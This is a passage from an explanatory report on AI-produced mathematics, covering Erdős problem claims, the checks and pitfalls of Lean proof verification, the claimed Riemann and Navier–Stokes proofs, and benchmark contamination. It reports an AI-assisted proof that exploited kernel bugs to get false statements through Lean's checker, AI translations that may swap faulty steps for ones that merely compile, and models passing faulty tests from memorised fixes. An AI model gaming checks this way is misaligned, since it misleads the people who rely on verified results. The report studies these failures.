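There is no sharp line between copying and legitimate research. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a range from reproducing a published solution to combining known techniques in a new way, which is also how mathematicians solve many problems. Adamczewski and Bloom add that experts can need considerable time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged old one. GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to problems 401, 728 and 729 lie somewhere in the middle of this range. Barreto, who was involved in all three, stresses that they closely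 follow earlier human arguments, and they seem to draw on work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance.

### Terence Tao's wiki

As AI solutions multiplied, Tao set up a public wiki to track them. It sorts contributions by what the AI did, how much people helped and whether comparable work already existed. Jiang and colleagues counted the entries in September 2026, when the wiki was no longer being updated and its latest data were from June 30.

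| Category on the wiki | Problems |
|---|---|
| AI with no significant human help, no comparable earlier work found | 57 |
| AI with no significant human help, comparable earlier work found afterwards | 24 |
| AI with no significant human help, building on work known beforehand | 37 |
| People and AI together | 116 |
| Literature search | 77 |
| Writing an existing proof in a formal language | 184 |

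Two smaller categories cover rewriting and computation. The first two rows are the best available evidence on how often a result that seems new turns out not to be. They contain 81 entries, and for 24 of them, about 30%, somebody later found comparable earlier work. The figure is rough because a problem can appear in more than one category and "comparable" work need not be a full solution. It may also rise, since a problem leaves the top row whenever someone finds comparable earlier work. Still, the 57 problems in the top row are many more than one would expect from the sceptics' best-known examples.

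The wiki is a poor measure of what AI can do. Its entries mix full solutions with partial, unverified and incorrect ones, and counting them gives an exercise the same weight as a hard conjecture, although Tao has long stressed that the problems vary widely in difficulty. There is also no record of how many problems people tried without success. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao complained that in AI mathematics generally, "successes are announced and failures are not."

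The number of claims that need a novelty check has grown sharply. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, collected 32,944 mathematics papers posted online between March 1 and August 20, 2026. In 1,712 of them, the authors disclosed that AI had made a substantive contribution, and the monthly share of such papers rose from 1.4% to 14.1%. These papers discuss 717 named open problems and, by their authors' descriptions, fully resolve 510 of them, or about three a day. Jin and colleagues used an AI model to read the descriptions and did not check the mathematics, so the 510 solutions are unverified. If experts need as long for each as DeepMind's team did, it will be a long time before most are thoroughly checked.

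### Results that held

Problem 728 was open, and AI solved the intended version. Barreto's first proof may have settled the wrong version, but two days later Aristotle produced a formal proof of the intended one from another GPT-5.2 Pro response. Tao wrote that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on an initial attempt. Literature searches found only similar results with similar proofs. Ten months later, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* still lists the problem as previously open, though minor and within reach of known methods.

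The proofs behind the nine resolutions that a separate DeepMind team announced in May 2026 are also valid, but it is generous to count them as nine solved problems. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the team attempted 353 formal statements, some of which were parts or variants of the same problem. The nine resolved statements belong to seven problems, and the agent unambiguously resolved four of those (26, 125, 152 and 846).

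The other three also depend heavily on wording. Problem 741 uses the word "density", which has several technical meanings. The agent disproved the statement for one meaning and proved it for another. A third remains open, although Bloom's site now marks the problem as solved. The agent settled two of the three parts of Problem 12. For Problem 138, it settled only a variant that Erdős had also posed. Both problems are therefore still open.

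Both failures are much less likely with famous problems, because many people know exactly what the question is and what earlier researchers have proved. Bloom contrasts the obscure problems behind many early AI successes with three that AI has since solved (the unit distance conjecture and problems 146 and 183), each of which many earlier papers had studied. For FrontierMath Erdős, he chose 68 problems whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Where Erdős's wording allowed several readings, Bloom chose one in advance, usually the hardest.

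OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 under the benchmark's standard conditions and three more in extra attempts with larger budgets. One of those three was Problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Bloom thinks was probably the oldest Erdős problem still open. The task is to choose n different positive whole numbers, none larger than N, so that no two selections from them have the same total. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8, …) work, with N equal to half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that N can never be smaller than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best previous construction reduced N to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that N can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ when n is large enough. Mathematicians had published bounds on this problem for decades, so it is very unlikely that an earlier solution had been forgotten.

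## What a computer-checked proof settles and what it leaves in dispute

Mathematicians found the mistakes in Aletheia's answers to Erdős problems by reading them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of code, which is too long for anyone to check that way. Lean makes it possible to trust such a proof, provided people also check a few things that Lean can't.

### How Lean checks a proof

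Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, uses the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd as an example. The author first defines a number n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k, then states that if n is odd, so is n². The proof has to produce a whole number that fits the definition for n². Since (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, the number 2k² + 2k works.

Authors seldom spell out every step. They give Lean short commands called tactics, and a large and complicated part of the software expands these into a full proof. That part has bugs, so Lean doesn't rely on it to decide whether a proof is correct. A much smaller part, the kernel, checks the finished proof and accepts it only if each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and theorems already proved. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) notes that people could in theory do this check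 by hand, but there are far too many steps.

The kernel does not check whether a definition matches its name. If someone mistakenly defined "odd" as n = 2k, Lean would accept the proof after only a small change. The theorem would still be called "the square of an odd number is odd", but it would be about even numbers.

### Misstated theorems

Most misformalisations are harder to spot. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a version in Lean that is easy to prove. It exploits the way Lean subtracts natural numbers, the whole numbers from 0 up. Since none of these are negative, Lean evaluates 6 − 20 as 0.

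In effect, Karazoupis's version asks for two primes p and q with p + q − N = 0, where N is the even number. In Lean, this equation is true whenever p + q is no larger than N, not only when p + q = N. The pair 3 and 3 therefore works for every even N from 6 upwards. All six kernels in the test correctly accepted the proof, because the misstated theorem is true. Karazoupis then checked 999,998 even numbers, and 3 + 3 equalled only one of them, 6.

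Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example of the opposite kind. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Someone who states this in Lean for all natural numbers has included 0, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would probably be noticed, because no proof of the statement would pass Lean's check. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof passes and nobody has a reason to recheck the statement.

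Experts often make such mistakes. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements that Google DeepMind runs. Its contributors have fixed 291 misformalisations, at least 83% of which arose when someone translated a clear and accurate problem into Lean. Far fewer came from errors in the original problem, such as the condition Erdős left out of Problem 75. To find errors, the team regularly runs AlphaProof, a DeepMind proving system, on the whole collection. When AlphaProof unexpectedly proves or disproves something, it is usually because the statement was wrong.

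Some statements are much harder to check than others. Mathlib lacks many of the definitions needed for the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, so one Lean version of the statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of extra code. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the theorem means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof by far the best evidence that the definitions are right. This makes sense, because a wrongly defined group would probably make the list incomplete and the theorem false.

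Sometimes a paper's Lean code doesn't state the paper's main result at all. Buzzard estimates that this is true for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but readers who see Lean code beside a paper may assume it covers everything.

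### Gaps, extra axioms and changed definitions

Lean's keyword "sorry" lets an author leave a step unproved. The editor shows two blue check marks when the kernel accepts a theorem, even if an earlier theorem that it depends on contains "sorry". The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore tells users to list the axioms behind a theorem, which reveals any such gap. A complete proof should depend on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Authors can also add their own axioms, so someone who adds the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom can then prove it in one line.

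Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny false proof that received both check marks. Lean can save time by running a calculation as compiled code and accepting the answer without checking it. For a request for a one-byte piece of text at an absurdly distant position, Lean's definition gave an empty result, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Lean could then prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. The proof's list of axioms showed the problem, because it had a fourth entry for the compiled calculation.

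This kind of fault has also affected serious research. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, Niels Voss recalls that some proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, a Chinese AI model for writing proofs, were false. They relied on a bug in an old version of Lean that could silently fill a gap with "sorry", and listing the axioms they used would have exposed them.

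Amateurs who claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean tend to make simpler mistakes. Logan (2025), in *Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis*, told the Lean forum that his year-long project compiled and contained no "sorry". David Loeffler, a number theorist, replied within four hours that the last line defined a statement without proving it. The statement also wasn't the Riemann hypothesis, because it placed zeros at certain points on the critical line but didn't rule out zeros elsewhere. The code also assumed the hard parts as axioms, and its 30th line could not have compiled.

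Logan accepted the criticism and posted new versions the same day, saying they fixed everything. They still didn't compile, and one used "admit", which means the same as "sorry". In another, the theorem named "zeta_resonator_proves_RH" stated only "True", which can be proved in Lean with one word. Several people on the forum suspected that Logan was relying on a language model. If so, the model had given him code that looked like a proof, and he had not tried to compile it, which would have shown him that it wasn't one.

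Changing a definition can have a similar effect. González's *MENTA v6* (2025) announced a Lean proof that a certain condition is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, but its code contained only a placeholder for the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. Hassanpour's *The Dissolution of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2025) claims to "dissolve" the problem by counting 1 as a prime. Lean allows anyone to define "prime" that way, but the resulting theorems are not about the primes in Riemann's problem.

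### Comparator

Lean's developers built Comparator to check proofs whose authors may be careless or dishonest, and their guidance groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with malicious ones. Someone the reviewer trusts writes a challenge file containing the statement, with the placeholder "sorry" where the proof would go. The author supplies a solution file with a theorem of the same name. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, then exports the proof as plain data and checks it outside the sandbox.

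| Possible fault | What Comparator does |
|---|---|
| A gap or an extra axiom | Rejects any axiom that is not on the reviewer's list |
| A different theorem, or a changed definition | Compares the proved statement with the challenge file |
| Code that tampers with the computer or the check | Keeps that code in the sandbox and checks only the exported proof |
| A bug in the kernel | Can run other kernels as well |
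| A challenge file that misstates the problem | Nothing |

Comparator would have rejected every version of Logan's file. It accepted Karazoupis's version of Goldbach's conjecture because the challenge was wrong. Jason Rute, who started the 2025 discussion, wanted mathematicians to write challenge files for well-known open problems in advance. People who later claimed a solution then couldn't choose the wording, and others would have time to find mistakes in the files.

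### When the kernel is wrong

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that contained no gaps and that Lean accepted. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, which made it possible to prove any statement, including false ones. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the exploit worked even through Comparator. Lean's developers posted a fix one hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug.

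The false proof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language. Nanoda checked the place that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. Nanoda's developer had already fixed its bug, but the check used a week-old version. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

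Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, took this as evidence that second checkers are not worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that the main kernel had missed. He compares a second checker to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that won't start when your main car breaks down. De Moura answers that the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs, and that users who rely on a second checker must keep it up to date. His answer seems stronger to the extent that bugs in different kernels are unrelated, but another kernel, lean4lean, had copied the relevant part of Lean's kernel and had the same bug.

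In October Lean began to include four additional kernels. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says that one of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The official Lean kernel checked that proof, so the assurance is partly circular. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also have a fault, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same method. A false theorem would now have to get past all of these checks at once.

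### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying he believed he had discovered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people announce such proofs every year and almost all are wrong. Alpöge published Lean code but no paper. According to Torres, he explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, a figure he later called a joke. The code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function.

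There was unusually little doubt about the statement. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and 11 months earlier Elliot Glazer had written in Rute's discussion that people had probably scrutinised it thoroughly. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and used two programs, one of them Comparator, to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

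Other people then repeated the remaining checks on their own machines, and the proof passed, so the Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem. Andrew Sutherland of MIT was the first outsider to compile the code, followed by Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled on computers at the University of Waterloo and that the theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. Lean's kernel accepted every file, and nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems behind the result. The Lean and Mathlib communities also ran con-leche, its Rust translation and several third-party checkers. On November 21 they declared "full confidence" in the proof, with the endorsement of the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean FRO, which develops Lean.

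Four days later Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same statements in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original 17 million. All six kernels accepted it after five hours. The rewrite follows the same argument, so it is not independent, but an error that depended on a quirk in the original code is unlikely to have carried over.

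Also on November 20, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who claimed to have proved the same hypothesis without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Readers will have to decide whether each problem is real and whether Masullo can repair it. They did not have to make such judgements about Alpöge's proof, although it was far longer.

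### The Navier–Stokes proofs

The question about the Navier–Stokes equations was whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for proving any one of four statements, labelled A to D. Proving A or B would show that flows with no outside force stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that a flow can blow up, possibly under a smooth outside force.

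On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a Lean proof of C and D. *Formal Conjectures* reports that its collection already contained the statement OpenAI used, and that OpenAI changed only details such as notation. As with the Riemann hypothesis, other people had written the statement before anyone claimed to have proved it.

OpenAI also published a written proof, but the Lean check is much weaker evidence for that. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI translating a written argument into Lean succeeds as soon as the code compiles, so it may silently replace a faulty step with one that works. They also prove that no computer program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. But people can still agree on what a particular statement means, and the criticism does not undermine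 the theorem. A mathematician who wants to learn the method from OpenAI's paper has more reason to worry, since the paper could contain errors that the Lean check did not cover.

On November 20, the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. Both proofs have Lean versions. The unforced result is stronger than OpenAI's because a force of zero also counts as smooth, and because nobody can attribute the blowup to an outside push.

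Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about who deserves credit for the September proof. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster posted about his progress with Alpöge and his dealings with OpenAI. Buckmaster and Alpöge's work built on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

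Both accounts could be partly true. If someone at OpenAI had heard which approach looked promising, that could have shaped the project even if Buckmaster's work never reached any person or model there. Commercial rivalry may also affect the dispute, since Alpöge works for OpenAI's main competitor. The dated records that *A Modest Proposal* calls for could settle much of the dispute, but the Lean code can't, because it would be the same whoever had the idea.

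### Human help, understanding and authority

Lean code doesn't show how much of a proof came from people either. In August 2026, Claude agents took 11 days to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic says that people wrote none of the mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal, though they sometimes commented on priorities. Andrew Wiles had already proved that theorem in the 1990s, whereas the Riemann proof was new and took an expert months of work with Claude.

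An earlier attempt suggests that this guidance mattered. In August Anthropic reported that Claude, when asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, had failed but had proved a lesser result along the way. Claude may have improved by November, though, so the comparison is far from conclusive. One could credit Alpöge with the main ideas because of the months of guidance, or credit Claude because number theorists had failed for more than 160 years without it. The kind of record that Jiang and colleagues propose would help settle the question.

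Many mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the Fermat project. His complaint is fair, since people already understood that theorem. The Riemann proof contains new ideas, but they are hard to extract. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist, told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling it will take years.

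Rubinstein has started writing a readable guide with the help of three AI systems. By November 22 it had reached 265 pages, but it still took the central inequality from the Lean code and reduced it to 13 unproved hypotheses. The unforced Navier–Stokes proof was further along, with a readable but incomplete written version, and the Euler proof was readable throughout. Tao describes such differences by how "digested" a proof is.

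An undigested proof is still very useful. Many published theorems assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and those that need it only for Dirichlet L-functions now hold without that assumption. People who study the code can also be confident that it contains a working argument, whereas a reader of Masullo's draft could spend months understanding an idea that turns out to fail.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, raises a more basic objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because he has not convinced himself by studying them. But mathematicians already rely on many theorems whose proofs they have never read, trusting a few referees. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat Lean's check. Buzzard refused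 to comment on the Fermat code until he had compiled it himself, on a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory that Anthropic had to lend him.

Friedman also objects that the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release list only "OpenAI" as author, which is highly unusual in mathematics. This deprives the mathematicians who worked on them of credit and leaves no named person to answer for mistakes. Three of the papers, none of which came with Lean code, had to be retracted because of a sign error.

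## Benchmark scores inflated by test questions seen in training

Lean can verify a model's proof of a particular theorem, but claims about a model's general ability usually rest on benchmark scores. Test questions in the training data can inflate those scores.

### How test questions reach a model

Companies train models on text from the internet, which includes many benchmarks, so a model may have been trained on the test questions. Sometimes the solutions are online even when the test is not. SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, takes its tasks from bugs that programmers had already fixed in public software projects, so the fixes were available before the benchmark existed. Near-duplicates are harder to find than exact copies. For example, a search for the wording of Erdős Problem 397 could easily miss the nearly identical question from China's 2012 olympiad test.

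Developers can also tune a model to a test without being dishonest or training on any of its questions. If a team builds 20 versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score, part of its lead is luck on those particular questions.

Answers can even leak through a test's own files. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a benchmark from research problems that were solved only recently or are still open. They had to rewrite comments that hinted at the answer, which appeared in 47 files. They also kept the files of an existing collection out of the test because at least 35 of them recorded the answer.

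### How much memorisation adds

Suppose a model has memorised a share c of the questions and always gets those right, and that it answers each of the others correctly with probability p. Its expected score is

c + (1 − c)p

With p = 0.5 and c = 0.3, this gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. A model that can do half the tasks therefore appears to do almost two-thirds of them.

Memorisation adds c(1 − p) to the score. That is 15 percentage points in this example, but only 3 for a model with the same c and p = 0.9, so a contaminated test makes weak models look closer to strong ones than they are. The formula simplifies real contamination, because a model may only partly remember a solution, or may have memorised mostly questions it could have answered anyway.

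### Ways to detect it

The most direct way to detect this is to search the training data for the test's text, but outsiders can seldom do so because companies rarely release that data. The search also misses paraphrases and translations, and finding a question in the data doesn't prove that the model memorized it.

Another method is to write new questions that closely match the old ones and compare the scores. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), writing GSM1k to match GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions, and models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to drop further. By the formula, an 8-point drop for a model with p = 0.6 would mean that it had memorised about a fifth of the old questions.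 The leading models of the time barely dropped, but they may still have memorised some questions, since memorisation adds little to a score that is already high. The comparison also depends on the new questions being exactly as hard as the old ones.

Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and varied the names and numbers. Scores tended to fall when the numbers changed. They fell much further, by up to 65%, when the team added an irrelevant remark, such as that some of the kiwis in a counting problem were smaller than average. These drops need not come from memorisation, because different numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and an irrelevant remark may cause errors even in a model that has never seen the original question.

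Both results are now mainly of historical interest. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) describes GSM8K as saturated, meaning current models answer nearly all of it correctly. Memorisation can hardly raise scores that are already so high.

Testers can also choose questions whose answers appeared after the model's training ended. Yao and colleagues collected 110 problems that people or AI systems solved in 2026, and found that choosing by date alone is not enough. For 55 of the problems, an AI system is credited with the key mathematics in the published solution. A model can't be said to rediscover a solution that a model from the same line found, so they exclude such problems separately for each model.

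Checking dates also doesn't help if the model can look up answers during the test. On 40 research problems with published solutions, seven AI agents each solved between 0 and 7 without internet access. With access, they solved up to 27, nearly always after fetching the published solution.

The remaining option is to keep the questions secret. This works well against accidental copying, but the secrecy is never complete, because a company's model has to receive the questions to answer them. Secrecy also means fewer people can spot mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 the organisation corrected 135 problems in its private mathematics benchmark and removed 12 more, which together made up 42% of the benchmark.

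### The FrontierMath dispute

The FrontierMath benchmark consists of several hundred original math problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 25.2%, up from the previous best of 2.0%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had seen many of the problems and solutions before the announcement.

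*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that nobody had actively told the mathematicians who wrote the problems about OpenAI's funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and their instructions forbade them even to email about the problems. According to the post, most of them probably expected only Epoch to run the benchmark.

Epoch AI soon gave its own account in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to their solutions, except for 50 that Epoch would keep to itself. Epoch was still finishing that set of 50 problems, so it could not yet have used it to check the score. The contract had prevented Epoch from publicly naming OpenAI without permission, which came only in time for the o3 announcement. But Epoch had been free to tell contributors that an AI company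 was the sponsor, and it accepted that it should have done so more systematically.

OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development. Its agreement with Epoch not to train on the problems was only verbal. Elliot Glazer, then Epoch's lead mathematician, personally thought the score was legitimate, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test of the model.

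When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and measured about 10%. Contamination is only one possible cause of the drop from 25%. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, the higher figure was probably an upper bound, from a version of o3 that used more computing power than the public one. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had mentioned "aggressive test-time compute settings" when announcing it, though listeners could easily have missed the implication. OpenAI had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use. OpenAI had also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a later set of 290.

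Such differences can change scores a great deal. On ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a different one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Contamination also does not easily explain o3's fall, because the released model presumably shared much of its training with the earlier one and should have memorized many of the same answers.

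A better test compares a model's results on problems OpenAI can see with its results on problems withheld from the company. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* allows this comparison for GPT-5 Pro, a later model, on the hardest part of the benchmark. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, including five of the 20 that Epoch had withheld. That is 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of the others, the opposite of what contamination would produce. Eight problems are too few to show a real difference, and the comparison doesn't directly test o3, but it gives no sign that OpenAI's access helped.

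The 25% was therefore probably a real score, but a poor guide to the model that people could use. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts the best score at 40.7% at the end of 2025, and *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) says it had since risen to 94% by September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest part, which now has 43 problems, so the model missed about one. Some of the rise may come from Epoch's corrections in June, because correct answers are marked as mistakes when the answer key is wrong.

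### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had more serious problems. Each task gives a model a description of a bug and the software from before the bug was fixed. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI created the benchmark by having three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and keeping 500. Companies then used it widely to advertise new models. By early 2026, the best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

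OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one task asked for an improvement to a program that draws diagrams of code, but its tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a programmer who solved the problem using another name would fail.

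In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the task description didn't mention. One task described only one of three bugs that the original programmer had fixed together, but the tests covered all three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed the tests for the other two.

About 82 of the benchmark's tasks, or 16%, are faulty. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, so by early 2026 a model that had not seen the test questions in training had almost no room left to improve its score.

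Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the two errors do not simply cancel out, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One needed a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly require. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the setting was added around version 4.1 of the software.

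In the earlier example, suppose 16% of the tasks have faulty tests that only a model with a memorised answer can pass. The contaminated model then scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.84 × 0.5, or about 0.59. An equally capable model that has memorised nothing scores 0.42. The faults lower both scores but widen the gap due to memorisation from 15 points to 17.

To look for memorised tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, with up to 15 turns per task. Given only a task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the exact fix. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the software word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced another fix from a short hint. All three had evidently been trained on some of the tasks. But OpenAI published striking examples, not the share of tasks each model had memorised, so nobody can estimate c and correct the old scores.

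In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged others to do the same. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, where its probing had found less contamination and no complete copy of a fix.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted that advice and estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. On the public tasks, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most about 70%, so the best models must have passed some broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes, which inflates scores. In other cases, the models may have guessed or remembered a hidden requirement.

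### Tests built from unsolved problems

OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, so a sceptic could question Astra's 98% for the same reason as o3's 25%. That objection does not apply to unsolved problems, because they have no known answer to leak. First Proof, a smaller project, uses questions whose answers mathematicians have found but not published.

In FrontierMath Erdős, which the first section introduced, models work without internet access, but Adamczewski and Bloom give them an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, none later than 2022. Each model gets one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with up to $300 and 72 hours to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. In the first run, GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures and scored 3%, while four other models scored 0%.

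The gap between Astra's 3% here and its 98% on FrontierMath's hardest part is not a measure of contamination, because the Erdős problems are much harder. The models also have to write their proofs in Lean, so a model could find the right argument and still score nothing. As an example of how much length Lean can add, Epoch AI cites the unit distance proof, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relies on.

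Other benchmarks avoid Lean by using problems whose answers an ordinary program can check, such as a network with certain properties. HorizonMath, built by Wang and colleagues, has 113 such problems, mostly unsolved. Many require an exact formula for a number known only approximately. The program compares the formula's value with the number to as many as 20 digits, and a match is strong evidence but not proof. The question gives at most five significant figures, to make it harder to fit a formula to the number. Most leading models score below 10%, though GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced three new results.

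This approach excludes most research mathematics, since such a program cannot check a proof of a general statement. The checking programs can also be wrong. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Epoch had to drop two problems from a similar collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, because the programs for checking them could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

The answer to an unsolved problem can leak into training data only after someone solves it. Epoch AI retires solved problems from the Open Problems collection, and its *About FrontierMath* explains that it reports no percentage scores for the collection. FrontierMath Erdős keeps its solved problems, but if a model was trained after a solution appeared, Epoch can leave out that problem and compare all models on the rest. Since August, 17 of the 68 Erdős problems have been solved, so a model trained on all 17 solutions would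 be tested on the remaining 51.

Leaving out solved problems prevents models from copying answers, but it is unfair to older models. Both problems Astra solved in the first run would be left out, so it would score zero on the rest. A newer model that solved a single remaining problem would appear to beat it, even if the two were equally able.

The filter also can't remove ideas learned from published solutions. Seven of the problems are about Sidon sets, sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Bloom thinks it unlikely, but possible, that one new insight would settle all seven. A model that learned such an insight from one published solution would have an advantage on the other problems, though mathematicians use each other's ideas in the same way. The solved problems are still useful for comparing models. If a later model fails on a problem that Astra solved, even though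 it may have seen the solution, it is probably worse at mathematics than Astra.

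## Selected successes, repeated attempts and hidden human help

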